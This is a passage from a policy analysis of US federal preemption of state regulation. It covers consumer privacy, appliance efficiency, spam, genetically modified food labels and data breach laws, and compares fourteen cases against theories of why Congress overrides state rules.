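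*Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) argues that the result closes the Republican route to preemption for at least two years but doesn't let Democrats pass a federal law alone. They would need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill. Rijo thinks state laws will most likely survive and expand. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, so stalled bills there may advance.

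A new bargain is possible. Pallone, who is in line to chair the House committee, sponsored the 2022 bill and accepted preemption in it. Bracy, in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, lists federal privacy legislation among the subjects the new majority could take up. The speaker in 2022 was a Californian, and the next will probably be Hakeem Jeffries of New York, but California's Democrats remain a large part of the party in the House. Privacy also has to compete for attention. Grande (2026), in *How A Dem-Led Congress Could Shape AI, Kids' Privacy Rules*, expects Democrats to focus on children's data and new AI models.

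### A minimum for Congress, or a veto over it?

California's law has influenced the federal debate more than any other state's law has, but people disagree about whether that influence has helped Americans in other states.

On the favorable reading, California set a minimum that Congress could not easily undercut. Large companies showed much more interest in a federal law after 2018, and Democrats could demand concessions in return for accepting preemption. The 2022 bill was stricter than Virginia's law and, on data collection and discrimination, stricter than California's. Weaker proposals since then have not passed. California has kept its law through two changes of party in the White House and has strengthened it, so the law is durable by the test used here.

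The minimum is political, though, and has no legal force. House Republicans were free to propose a much weaker law in 2026, and a different election result might have let them keep pursuing it. Their bill also failed for ordinary reasons, such as a short calendar and a lack of Democratic support, so its failure is weak evidence that Congress cannot go below California's standard.

On the unfavorable reading, California used its power in Congress to block stronger protection for everyone else. Only five states had comprehensive privacy laws in July 2022. The federal bill would have protected people in the other 45 and given Californians a wider right to sue. Eighteen more states have since passed laws, most of them weaker than the bill, and 27 still have none. In 2022 California protected its freedom to write new rules more than it protected its existing ones. It used that freedom in 2023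 to pass the law that led to its one-request deletion system.

This argument assumes that the 2022 bill would have passed without California's opposition. Pelosi's refusal was enough to keep it off the House floor, but Cantwell could have stopped it in the Senate anyway. The 2024 bill failed mainly over Republican objections, and the 2026 bill divided the parties from the start. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some earlier efforts failed after lawmakers from California "and other states" opposed preemption. California's resistance probably made a federal law less likely in 2022, but it explains less of what happened afterward.

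A federal floor, which would let states keep stricter rules, would satisfy California but do little for companies, because they would still have to follow 23 state laws as well as the federal one. As states pass more privacy laws, companies have more to gain from a ceiling, which would override stricter state rules, but more states have such rules to lose. In 2022 California's delegation had the most at stake, but by 2026 Pallone was also defending a Maryland law.

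## Four shorter cases: appliances, spam, food labels and data breaches

People arguing about state regulation usually cite cars, tobacco, climate and privacy, partly because those fights were long and dramatic. The four cases here drew less attention but had clearer outcomes. Congress replaced state rules for home appliances with federal standards of similar strength, and state laws on spam and genetically modified food with weaker federal ones. It never passed a general law on data breaches, and all fifty states wrote their own.

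### Appliance efficiency, 1974 to 1987

In 1974 Governor Ronald Reagan of California signed the Warren-Alquist Act, which created a state energy commission that could set minimum efficiency standards for appliances, so that the state would need fewer new power plants. The commission's first standards for refrigerators took effect in 1977, and by then New York had also adopted standards for some products.

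Manufacturers opposed nearly all of these rules. *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards* (Nadel and Goldstein 1996), a history by members of two groups that later negotiated with the industry, reports that when President Carter proposed mandatory federal standards, manufacturers used the bill to restrict the states. The resulting 1978 law required the Department of Energy to set standards that could preempt state ones. It also required the department to consider the effects on manufacturers, which many in the industry expected would keep it from setting any standards.

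Carter's administration proposed standards but did not finish them, and President Reagan's opposed them on principle. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued over the delay. The department responded with what critics called a "no-standard standard". The law required a federal standard only if it would save a significant amount of energy. The department predicted that the market would produce large savings anyway, then compared them with the savings from weak standards. If buyers' choices alone would cut a refrigerator's yearly use by 300 kilowatt-hours and the proposed standard would cut it by 320, the department credited the standard with only the extra 20. It concluded that the extra savings were too small to justify regulation.

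Under the 1978 law, that conclusion could block state standards too, so manufacturers might have faced no federal or state efficiency rules. In *NRDC v. Herrington* (1985), the D.C. Circuit rejected the department's reasoning and ordered it to reconsider. Hodges (2021) explains that the ruling also removed the preemption that came with the federal decision, just as more states were preparing to regulate.

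Some other states considered copying California's appliance standards of the 1970s but found that they would gain little, because those standards had already improved the appliances sold in their own stores. In 1984 California adopted strict new limits for refrigerators and central air conditioners, which gave those states a reason to copy California. By 1986 Arizona, Florida, Kansas, Massachusetts and New York had standards for at least one product.

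The home appliance industry then offered to negotiate with NRDC. By mid-1986 they had agreed on national efficiency levels for a range of appliances and a schedule for the Department of Energy to consider stricter ones. In return, the advocates accepted stronger preemption. Both sides wanted the levels written into the statute so that the department could not again decide to set none. Congress passed the agreement almost unchanged. Reagan refused to sign it in November 1986, but Congress passed it again and he signed the National Appliance Energy Conservation Act in March 1987. This was almost 13 years after California's law but only 20 months after *Herrington*.

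States could still regulate products that federal standards did not cover. Massachusetts ordered standards for light bulbs and fluorescent tubes, and its legislators proposed others for electric motors. The prospect of more state rules led to another round of negotiations, and Congress set national standards for many of these products in 1992.

For products already under federal standards, a state may ask the department to waive preemption, but the test is much harder to meet than the one for California's car rules. The state has to show "unusual and compelling" energy interests, and its rule may not significantly burden the national manufacture or sale of the product. In 2005, California applied for a waiver to limit the water used by clothes washers. The department refused. A federal appeals court overturned the refusal in 2009, but California never enforced the rule.

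Nadel and Goldstein report that the average new refrigerator used 1,726 kilowatt-hours a year in 1972 and 653 in 1994, a fall of 62 percent. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference would save a household about $161 a year. Higher electricity prices and rebates from power companies contributed to the fall, but the largest improvements came around when new standards took effect, and progress nearly stopped after the last of them in the early 1990s. This timing is good evidence that the standards mattered, though it doesn't show how much of the effect came from California's rules and how much from the federal ones.

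The 1987 act has lasted through six changes of party in the White House, partly because one clause forbids the department to weaken a standard it has already issued. In 2004 a federal appeals court used the clause to stop the Bush administration from relaxing a new standard for air conditioners. But the clause does not make officials write stricter standards on time. NRDC counted missed deadlines for twenty products between 2016 and 2020 and sued in October 2020.

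The clause also does not bind Congress. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to void recent rules for commercial refrigerators, walk-in coolers and gas tankless water heaters. That May the Department of Energy proposed to repeal or loosen standards for many other products. Federal preemption remains broad. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that federal law barred Berkeley, California, from banning gas pipes in new buildings, because the ban prevented residents from using gas appliances that met federal standards.

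### Spam, 2003

On September 23, 2003, California Governor Gray Davis signed SB 186, which banned unsolicited commercial e-mail to or from California. The legislature estimated that spam made up about 40 percent of American e-mail traffic and cost California organizations more than $1.2 billion a year. Because spammers often worked abroad and hid their identities, the law applied to the company whose product a message advertised as well as to the sender. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message, up to $1 million for each mailing.

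A company that sent the same advertisement to 5,000 Californians without their consent could therefore owe the full $1 million. If it had taken reasonable care to prevent such messages, the limits fell to $100 per message and $100,000 per mailing.

Businesses could not easily follow the law for Californians alone, since an e-mail address does not show where its owner lives. *Spam Gets Canned* (Archie, 2003) reports that marketers lobbied Congress to pass a federal law before SB 186 took effect on January 1, 2004. Congress was already working on spam bills, and more than 35 states had spam laws of some kind, so California's law did more to speed up the federal law than to cause it. President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, twelve weeks after Davis signed SB 186, and the act took effect the same day California's ban would have.

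In the act's findings, printed in *108th Congress Public Law 187*, Congress cited the problem of unknown locations and concluded that differing state laws had not worked. That may have been true of the older laws, but Congress had no evidence on California's new one, which had never been in force.

| | California's SB 186 | CAN-SPAM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before sending an advertisement | The sender needs the recipient's direct consent or an existing business relationship | The sender does not need consent |
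| If the recipient objects | A business with an existing relationship must offer a way to opt out | Any sender must stop within ten business days |
| Who can sue | Recipients, e-mail providers and the state attorney general | Federal and state officials and internet providers |
| Basic damages | $1,000 per message | Up to $250 per message for states and up to $100 for internet providers |

Federal law thus let any company send people advertisements until they asked it to stop. A recipient who wanted no advertisements might have to ask thousands of companies separately, and could not sue a company that ignored the request. But the act also gave residents of states without a spam law their first right to opt out, and allowed prison sentences for the worst abuses.

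The act displaces state laws that specifically regulate commercial e-mail, except where they prohibit "falsity or deception", according to the U.S. Code. General state laws on fraud, trespass and contracts also survive. California therefore lost its consent rule but could keep its ban on forged sender information and misleading subject lines. Recipients can still sue over violations of that ban.

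Courts are still deciding how much deception a state may punish. Inside Class Actions' *Recent Class Actions Under State Anti-Spam Laws Target Retail Email Marketing Practices* (2025) notes that two federal appeals courts have held that the CAN-SPAM Act preempted state claims over technical inaccuracies, which they did not consider real deception.

In 2025 Washington State's highest court read the state's spam law to cover any false or misleading information in a subject line. Customers soon sued national retailers over subject lines such as those saying a sale was about to end when the store later extended it. Several trial judges have rejected the retailers' preemption defense, according to Inside Class Actions' *District Courts Appear Skeptical of CAN-SPAM Preemption and Constitutional Challenges to CEMA* (2026). The state legislature responded to the suits by cutting damages from $500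 to $100 per message and requiring proof that the company knew, or should have known, that the subject line was misleading. These changes apply only to suits filed from June 11, 2026 (Mondaq's *Washington State’s CEMA Amendment*, 2026). In October the preemption question was before the Ninth Circuit, whose ruling could end many of the suits (Mondaq's *Washington CEMA Claims*).

The evidence that the federal act reduced spam is mostly discouraging. In 2005 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Congress that the act was effective and that consumers were receiving less spam than in 2003, but it gave much of the credit to better filters. It also found that 89 percent of online retailers honored opt-out requests, whereas 66 percent of opt-out links in commercial e-mail had failed before the act, according to Chief Marketer's *FTC*. The earlier figure was not limited to established retailers,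 so the two are not directly comparable.

Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, tested the law's effect using about two million spam messages sent between 1998 and 2008 to addresses that a software company had set up to attract spam. He found no visible effect on monthly volume. Compliance with two of the three requirements he tested did not change after the act passed, and compliance with the third fell. The share of spam sent from American computers did not fall, so there was no sign that the act had driven spammers abroad.

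These results can be reconciled with the retail figures because bait addresses mostly attract spammers who ignore the law, whereas a retailer with a reputation to protect has good reason to obey it. A computer program also judged compliance from simple clues, such as the word "unsubscribe", and could not reliably tell whether subject lines were accurate.

Kigerl later examined 5.5 million messages and compared the amount of spam each month with news reports of enforcement. *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) reports that more trials and convictions predicted less spam the following month, while fines had no apparent effect. He recommends letting consumers sue and requiring consent, as California had tried to do. But his study cannot show that SB 186 would have worked better, because many spammers were beyond the practical reach of any American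 court.

Congress has left the act's basic rules in place through four changes of party in the White House. The FTC (2019) reviewed its own regulation under the act and kept it unchanged. According to Manatt's *FTC Keeps CAN-SPAM As Is*, the agency treated requests for a consent requirement as outside its authority. That means only Congress can now give Americans the general protection that California passed in 2003.

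### Genetically modified food labels, 2014 to 2016

Vermont's law, which Governor Peter Shumlin signed in May 2014, required many packaged foods made with genetic engineering to be labeled as such starting July 1, 2016. It exempted meat, milk and restaurant meals, among other foods. A company that broke the law could owe up to $1,000 a day for each product.

Supporters argued that consumers had a right to know how companies made their food. Opponents pointed to a broad scientific consensus that these foods posed no additional risk, and feared that consumers would read a prominent label as a warning.

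Connecticut and Maine had passed labeling laws earlier, but neither law would take effect until other states acted. Connecticut's required action by four more states, including one on its border, and a combined population of at least 20 million in the northeastern states with labeling laws. Maine's required laws in five contiguous states, including Maine, which gave New Hampshire an effective veto because no other state borders Maine. These clauses protected local businesses from having to comply alone, and Vermont's law satisfied neither. But about half the states had labeling bills or ballot measures pending, and Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that food companies feared this wider movement more than a single unusual state.

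The industry sued Vermont and asked Congress to preempt state labeling laws. In April 2015 a federal judge refused to block Vermont's law. That July the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill that would have barred states from requiring labels and left labeling voluntary. A similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016, far short of the 60 votes it needed.

With Vermont's deadline less than four months away, General Mills, Mars, Kellogg and other companies announced that they would label their products nationwide. Vermont has only about 0.2 percent of the country's people, but printing a few extra words on every package cost almost nothing, and making separate packages for Vermont would have cost much more. The companies' main worry was that the words would discourage buyers everywhere.

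Congress reached a compromise that summer, and President Obama signed it on July 29, 2016, about two years and three months after Vermont passed its law and 28 days after Vermont's law took effect. The federal law made disclosure mandatory, which the House bill had not, but let companies choose a less visible form. They could use text, a symbol or a digital code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. The law did not provide for fines or give the Department of Agriculture the power to recall unlabeled food.

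The department's rules also exempted highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. A soft drink sweetened with syrup from genetically modified corn could therefore have needed a label under Vermont's law but not under the federal rules. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the department had been wrong to exclude all such foods.

Congress ended state labeling rules immediately, but companies did not have to comply with the federal system until January 2022. For more than five years, shoppers had no enforceable right to the information in any state, although some companies kept their voluntary labels. States may now adopt only labeling rules identical to the federal ones, though the federal law preserves remedies under other state laws, such as those against deceptive advertising.

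Congress had dealt with nutrition labels differently in 1990. Food companies again wanted to avoid a variety of state rules, but according to Fu and Phillips-Robins, legislators wrote strict federal requirements and let states enforce them. States could no longer set their own rules.

Vermont's labels were in force so briefly that evidence on their effects is limited. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys of consumers in Vermont and the rest of the country and estimated that opposition to genetically modified food fell by 19 percent in Vermont after labels appeared. This is evidence against the fear that labels would alarm people, although the surveys measured attitudes, not purchases.

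### Data breaches, 2002 to 2018

In April 2002 hackers broke into a California state data center that held payroll records for about 265,000 public employees, including the governor. The employees did not hear about it for weeks. That September, Governor Davis signed the country's first general breach-notification law, which took effect in July 2003.

The law required any business or state agency that lost control of certain unencrypted data to tell the Californians affected "without unreasonable delay". It covered names held together with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a financial account number and the code needed to use it. It applied to companies based elsewhere if they did business in California, and customers harmed by a violation could sue. Because encrypted data was exempt, companies had a reason to improve their security before a breach.

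ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal records to employers, insurers and others, made the law famous. Thieves had posed as legitimate customers and bought data on many thousands of people. In February 2005 the company notified about 35,000 Californians, as the state required. People elsewhere asked why it had told only Californians, and attorneys general in other states demanded that it notify their residents too. ChoicePoint then notified about 110,000 more people across the country. In 2006 it agreed to pay $15 million to settle federal charges that it had failed to check who was buying its data.

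The scandal gave other legislatures a reason to act and a law to copy. About twenty states passed breach laws in 2005 alone. The last two states to pass one, South Dakota and Alabama, did so in March 2018, fifteen and a half years after California. The laws have similar structures but differ on what data they cover, how quickly companies must give notice and whether companies can skip notice if they judge the risk of harm to be low.

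A company can resolve most of these differences by following the strictest rule. If one breach affects people in Florida, Alabama and South Dakota, where the deadlines are 30, 45 and 60 days, the company can notify everyone within 30 days. But some requirements conflict. Many states require the notification letter to describe what happened, while Massachusetts forbids it to describe the nature of the breach, so a company may need a separate version for Massachusetts.

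Industry groups asked Congress for a single standard almost as soon as other states began to act. Many wanted companies to notify customers only when a breach created a significant risk of identity theft or fraud. Companies argued that people would start to ignore warnings if they often received them about harmless incidents. Consumer groups answered that companies should not decide whether a risk was serious, because they had reputations to protect.

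Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced a federal breach notification bill in 2003. The House passed a different one by voice vote in December 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2015 President Obama proposed a national 30-day deadline for notification, and a House committee approved another bill by 29 votes to 20. That July, 47 attorneys general urged Congress not to preempt their states' laws. By then 47 states had such laws, so a federal law that barred stricter state rules would have newly protected few people and weakened the rules for many more.

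Congress set notification rules for health records in 2009 but has left general breach notification to the states, which have kept all of their authority and continue to tighten their laws. In California, for example, a 30-day deadline for notifying consumers replaced a flexible timing rule in January 2026.

Because states adopted their laws in different years, researchers can compare identity theft in places with and without them. In 2011, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti did this using consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Total identity theft would fall by a smaller percentage, because thieves also get information from stolen wallets and mail, which these laws do not affect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, since people who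 receive a breach notice may be more likely to discover and report a theft.

The legal scholar Aniket Kesari later used a longer series of complaints and separated the laws by provision. Basic notices to consumers and the right to sue had little effect. Laws that also made companies notify state regulators reduced reported identity theft by about 10 percent. He also found that reports rose by about 4 percent under laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches, which gives some support to the industry's warning about too many notices.

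Breach notices may change companies more than consumers. In a 2016 RAND survey, only 11 percent of people who had received a notice said they had stopped dealing with the company. Corporate security officers told researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007 that notification laws had led their companies to encrypt more data and had helped them get money and attention for security. Those officers had an interest in larger budgets, but their account fits Kesari's finding that a law works better when companies have to report breaches to a regulator.

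## Why some state laws became national standards and others were overridden

Congress overrode California's ban on spam within twelve weeks, but it has left the regulation of data breaches to the states for 24 years. Legal scholars have several explanations for such differences, and each fits some cases better than others.

### Fourteen cases compared

The table lists the cases in order of first state action. It counts the years from that action to the first federal statute that led to national requirements, or to late 2026 where Congress has passed none.

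| Case | First state rule | First federal statute | Years | Ending | Powers left to states | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smog from cars | 1959 | 1965 | 6 | Ceiling of similar strength, with a waiver | California sets limits and others may copy them | Yes |
| Cigarette labels and advertising | 1965 | 1965 | Under 1 | Weaker ceiling | Sales, taxes and smoking areas | Yes, though Congress loosened it in 2009 |
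| Appliance efficiency | 1974 | 1987 | 13 | Ceiling of similar strength | Products without a federal standard | Yes |
| Smoke-free places | 1975 | None | 51 | Stalemate | All | Yes |
| Nutrition labels | Late 1980s | 1990 | A few | Ceiling of similar strength | Enforcement | Yes |
| Tobacco products and marketing | 1994 | 2009 | 15 | Settlement, then a ceiling on products and a floor on sales | Sales, taxes and some limits on advertising | Yes, with weaker review of new products |
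| Data breaches | 2002 | None | 24 | Uniformity without Congress | All | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide from cars | 2002 | None | 24 | National regulations, then stalemate | California's older waivers, under challenge | No |
| Spam | 2003 | 2003 | Under 1 | Weaker ceiling | Laws against deception | Yes |
| Fire-safe cigarettes | 2004 | None | 22 | Uniformity without Congress | All | Yes |
| Carbon markets | 2006 | None | 20 | Stalemate | All | Yes |
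| Genetically modified food labels | 2014 | 2016 | 2 | Weaker ceiling | Identical rules, and laws against deception | Yes |
| Tobacco age of 21 | 2016 | 2019 | 3 | Floor | Stricter limits | Yes |
| Consumer privacy | 2018 | None | 8 | Stalemate | All | Yes |

Some of the dates are matters of judgment. Other states had spam laws before California's, the 1994 entry marks Mississippi's lawsuit, and carmakers had no protection from state rules until 1967. The table leaves out the climate superfund and disclosure laws because courts are still deciding whether states may enforce them.

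All eight federal statutes have lasted, and so have most of the state programs that never led to a federal statute. The exception is the carbon dioxide rules for cars, which depended throughout on decisions by a federal agency.

Congress also passed the three weaker federal laws quickly, each within about two years of the state rule and either before that rule took effect or within a month afterward. The federal limits on car smog and the appliance standards, which were about as strict as California's, took much longer. By then California had a working program, and companies were already selling products that met its rules. A state whose law has not yet taken effect has less to bargain with. Nutrition labels are an exception, because Congress wrote strict rules soon after the states began to act.

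### Why companies ask for federal rules

In 1985 Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that industry had helped bring about the first major federal air pollution laws. Carmakers and soft coal producers faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state rules, so they asked Congress for a uniform federal rule that would override the state ones. In *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), DeShazo and Freeman call this idea "defensive preemption theory".

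The carmakers asked for federal regulation when they thought it would protect them from the states. Their support helps explain the car laws of 1965 and 1967, but it explains the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments less well. The carmakers lobbied hard against those amendments, and Congress passed strict limits anyway, according to *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*, an encyclopedia entry. By then pollution had become a national issue for which Senator Edmund Muskie and President Nixon both wanted credit, and the carmakers could not control what Congress did.

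The theory is also better at predicting when companies will ask for a federal law than whether they will get one. Carmakers, cigarette companies, appliance manufacturers, food companies and e-mail marketers all asked for one and got it. Companies that hold personal data have asked for a national rule on breaches since 2005 and on privacy since 2018, without success.

In other cases the industry had little reason to ask for preemption. A restaurant in Minnesota only has to follow Minnesota's smoking rules, so different rules in Ohio cost it nothing. Cigarette manufacturers could cheaply make a separate fire-safe version for New York. The owner of a coal plant outside the northeastern carbon market did not have to buy allowances. Differing state laws lead to defensive preemption only if the same companies have to follow several of them and find it expensive.

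### A worked example

Suppose an industry sells one million generators a year. Each strict state accounts for 12 percent of sales, or 120,000 units, and its rule adds $100 to the cost of each. Making a separate version for a state costs another $60 million a year. With one strict state, selling two versions therefore costs the industry:

120,000 × $100 + $60 million = $72 million

Using the strict design nationwide would cost $100 million, so the industry makes two versions. A federal rule that added $80 to the cost of every unit would cost $80 million, which is worse for the industry than the single state's rule, so the industry has no reason to ask for a federal rule.

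If a second state of the same size passes a different rule and no single design can satisfy both, the industry needs three versions. These cost $144 million, which makes the $80 federal rule attractive.

| Yearly cost to the industry | One strict state | Two strict states, same rule | Two strict states, different rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate versions | $72 million | $84 million | $144 million |
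| Federal rule at $80 a unit | $80 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Federal rule at $20 a unit | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |

In general, if *k* states have different rules, the industry gains from a federal rule that costs less than $72 × *k* per unit. In the middle column, even a second state that copies the first one exactly can make a federal rule worthwhile, though only just. Similarly, in the 1990s carmakers offered cleaner cars nationwide to keep northeastern states from adopting California's program.

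The threat of a second state rule can be enough to make an industry prefer a federal one. If the industry sees an even chance that another state will pass a different rule, its expected cost is $108 million, halfway between $72 million and $144 million, so it would already prefer the $80 federal rule. Carmakers asked Congress for preemption in 1967, while New York and Pennsylvania were still preparing their standards.

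In every column, a federal rule at $20 a unit costs the industry less than making separate versions. It also costs $60 million a year less than the $80 rule, however many states have acted. The industry therefore always has a reason to lobby for the weak rule, but once a second state adopts a strict law, it is willing to settle for the strong rule if it cannot get the weak one. The American Prospect's *Trumping State Regulators and Juries* (2017) criticizes industries that persuade Congress to create weak programs to displace strong state ones, citing the chemical industry's long campaign as an example.

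This helps explain why the early overrides were weak. When only one state has a strict law, companies have reason to ask only for a weak federal one. The spam and genetically modified food cases roughly fit this pattern. Food companies, for example, mainly feared Vermont's law and the laws that might follow it. Cigarettes fit less well. In 1965 cigarette companies faced a federal agency's rule as well as state action, yet they still got a mild label, probably more because of their influence in Congress than because of the cost of printing different packs.

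The result also assumes that companies pay the $60 million every year. If most of it is a one-time cost of designing the second version, they have less to gain from a federal rule once they have spent the money. A single strict state would then cost them about $12 million a year, and even the $20 federal rule would cost them more. Companies that have already adapted to state laws may therefore stop asking for federal ones. Cigarette manufacturers, for example, had no need to ask for a federal law once they had converted all their brands.

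### When both sides want a federal law

Industry support alone is rarely enough to pass a federal law. DeShazo and Freeman argue that state regulation can also lead environmental groups and state governments to ask for one. Environmental groups want companies elsewhere to share the cost, and states want to stop their own industries from losing business to states with looser rules. When industry turns to Congress at the same time as these groups and states, for different reasons, the states have hit what they call the "regulatory sweet spot".

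The appliance law is the clearest example of a bargain between industry and advocates. Manufacturers wanted to stop the spread of state standards, and environmental advocates wanted to get around a hostile administration. The 2009 tobacco law followed a similar bargain between Philip Morris and health groups.

DeShazo and Freeman developed their account using climate policy as a current example. In 2007 they expected the United States to pass a climate law soon, built around a national carbon market. They thought environmental groups and companies might agree on that design. Carbon dioxide does little local harm, so environmental groups could accept a market that let some plants keep polluting, while companies could compete for free allowances and other favors.

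They were right about the form of the bill that passed the House in 2009, but it failed in the Senate. The political scientist Samuel Trachtman notes that Democrats could not pass substantial climate legislation even with the presidency and a supermajority in Congress. The lobbies' agreement in 2007 did not secure the 60 votes needed in 2010. The 1998 tobacco bill also lacked the votes, falling three short after the companies withdrew.

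In *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, Jason Johnston (2014) focuses on states rather than lobbies. He argues that heavily developed states supported federal air pollution law because they were already moving toward regulation, and national minimum standards imposed similar costs on less developed states that competed with them for industry. He thinks a federal climate law failed because most states would clearly have lost from it in the short and medium term.

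This fits the Senate vote count better, since senators represent states and many came from places that depended on coal or manufacturing. It fits the product cases less well, because a food label costs a company the same wherever its factory is, so Vermont had no competitive advantage to gain by making other states adopt its rule. Johnston's account works best for pollution from factories and power plants, where a strict state can lose jobs to a lax one.

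Arguments for uniformity also came up in the climate debate, but they did not produce a law. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Climate Legislation Federalism Choices* reports that Senator Lindsey Graham and others worried about a "patchwork" of state requirements before they published their 2010 bill. Graham then withdrew. A defensive bargain may require worry about a patchwork, but senators who share that worry can still oppose the federal rule on offer.

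### One state with a standing role

Ann Carlson, a legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change* (2008) that federal law made the most important state climate programs possible. This reverses the order described by Elliott and his colleagues, who had argued that state activity leads to federal law. Carlson expanded her argument in a longer article in 2009.

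In her account, Congress gives one state or group of states special power to regulate and requires it to meet national environmental standards. She calls such a state a "super-regulator". The state tries a stricter rule, the federal government adopts a similar one, and the state then goes further. She counts at least nine rounds of this in California's car standards and says federal limits usually followed within a year or two. The model years for the main limits mostly support her, with gaps of one to three years, although Congress had set some of the targets itself.

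Carlson's other example is the Ozone Transport Commission, a group of northeastern states. Congress created the commission in 1990 and that year also set up a national market in permits to emit sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The northeastern states borrowed the idea for nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, and emissions stayed 11 to 20 percent below the program's cap each year from 1999 to 2002. EPA then extended a version of the program to eleven more states, mostly in the Midwest and South. The northeastern states used nearly the same design for carbon dioxide in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative.

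The arrangement lets one state test a rule before the whole country has to pay for it, while manufacturers face only two standards. But it takes power from the other states. *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution*, a law review article, called for an end to the 1967 preemption clause, arguing that it severely restricted states' ability to deal with an urgent problem.

Carlson's examples have fared differently since 2008. The northeastern carbon market has lasted, while California's greenhouse-gas rules for cars have not. The northeastern states drew on experience they had gained under federal law, and no president can take that experience away. California's rules depend on federal permission, which EPA has refused, withdrawn and restored, and which Congress voided for three newer programs.

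Carlson was also too optimistic about how far the pattern would extend. In *The President, Climate Change, and California* (2013), Carlson advised President Obama to build on California's example and thought he could conceivably create a national carbon market under existing law. Obama's administration tried a less direct route with the Clean Power Plan, which the Supreme Court suspended and later ruled beyond EPA's power. Legal Planet's *Have We Begun the Third Age of Climate Law?* (2023) concludes that the 2016 election showed the dangers of relying on administrative action.

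Congress has rarely made a state a super-regulator, with a standing right to exceed a federal ceiling. Only the car rows in the table have one. Carlson proposed giving California that right over appliances, and later criticized lax federal standards and delays in issuing them in *Energy Efficiency and Federalism* (2016). Appliance manufacturers have little reason to agree to the proposal, because they would give up much of the preemption they won in 1987. Carmakers accepted California's exception in 1967 because they had not yet won preemption.

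### Preemption as a way to force a debate

Most of the debate over preemption weighs uniform rules and federal expertise against local experiments and accountability, as Adkins and colleagues describe. *Against Preemption* (Hills, 2007) instead examines how preemption affects Congress.

Roderick Hills argues that Congress tends to avoid divisive subjects. Its members represent a large and varied country, so they often prefer to leave hard choices to agencies and spend their time on services for constituents. A state law that burdens business can force Congress to consider a subject it had ignored, because the affected companies ask Congress to override the law.

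Hills therefore recommends that judges let a state law stand when the federal statute is unclear. Business groups have a steadier interest in seeking preemption than other groups have in resisting it, so they are more likely to bring the matter back to Congress. Opponents of preemption also tend to rely on publicity, which makes the resulting debate more visible.

The Supreme Court has not consistently followed such a rule. It decided more than six preemption cases a term from 1983 to 2003 and upheld preemption in about half of them, according to a count cited by the Cato Institute. Legal Planet's *The Legal Barricades Protecting State Climate Policy* (2025) notes that in *Sackett*, a more recent wetlands case, the Court required "exceedingly clear language" for a statute to significantly change the balance between federal and state power. If the Court applied that requirement widely, companies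 would need clearer statutes to override state laws, and Hills's theory would get a better test.

Privacy is good evidence for Hills's argument that state laws can put an issue on Congress's agenda. Federal privacy bills had stalled for years before California acted in 2018, and committees have since debated three detailed proposals. Vermont's food labels had the same effect. But Hills predicts a debate, which is easier to get than a law, and the privacy debate has not yet protected anyone outside the states that passed their own laws.

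Getting a subject onto Congress's agenda does not ensure a careful debate either. Congress overrode California's spam law before anyone could see how it worked. In 2019 it raised the minimum age for buying tobacco through a spending bill, and in 2025 it used a procedure with limited debate to void California's waivers. Companies seeking preemption have reason to prefer a fast or obscure procedure, because publicity helps their opponents.

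### What Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins compare a wider range of technologies, including aviation and nuclear power. They find that Congress has usually preempted state law for one of three purposes: to keep conflicting rules from dividing a national industry, to stop one unusual state from setting policy for the country, or to draw on federal expertise.

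Aviation needed uniform rules. In 1958, after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft that followed separate flight rules, Congress created a single federal agency to manage the airspace. Nuclear power required expertise that most states lacked. The federal regulator keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant, which most state agencies would struggle to match.

Their main conclusions can be checked against the fourteen cases.

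| Conclusion | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Congress usually supplies a federal rule when it preempts | All the federal statutes in the comparison | Food labels had a gap of more than five years between preemption and compulsory federal disclosure |
| Major preemption laws are usually bipartisan | Appliances, spam, tobacco in 2009 | The 2025 resolutions against California's waivers passed the Senate almost entirely on party lines |
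| The best time is after state rules conflict but before they become entrenched | Car smog, nutrition labels, appliances | Cigarettes in 1965, when the conflict had barely begun |
| Congress rarely preempts a whole field | Every federal statute leaves states some power | None |

The 2025 resolutions are also a partial exception to the first conclusion. Federal greenhouse-gas standards for cars were still in force when Congress voided the waivers, but EPA repealed those standards eight months later, which shows that preemption can outlast the federal rule that accompanied it.

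The conclusion about timing deserves the most attention because it gives both sides a reason to hurry or to wait. For example, Congress waited too long to act on data breaches, and by 2015 nearly every state had a data breach law and an attorney general ready to defend it.

The number of state laws is a poor measure of how entrenched they are. More than 35 states had spam laws when Congress overrode them, but those laws had little effect, and few officials had built programs around them. Data breach laws gave attorneys general a steady role, and companies were used to complying with them. Privacy may now be somewhere between the two, with 23 state laws but only one dedicated state privacy agency.

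Fu and Phillips-Robins also argue that an unusual state law justifies federal action only if the law is flawed and likely to become a national standard in practice. They see Vermont's labels as the clearest case. The test is useful in principle but hard to apply during a dispute, because every industry seeking preemption calls the state law flawed.

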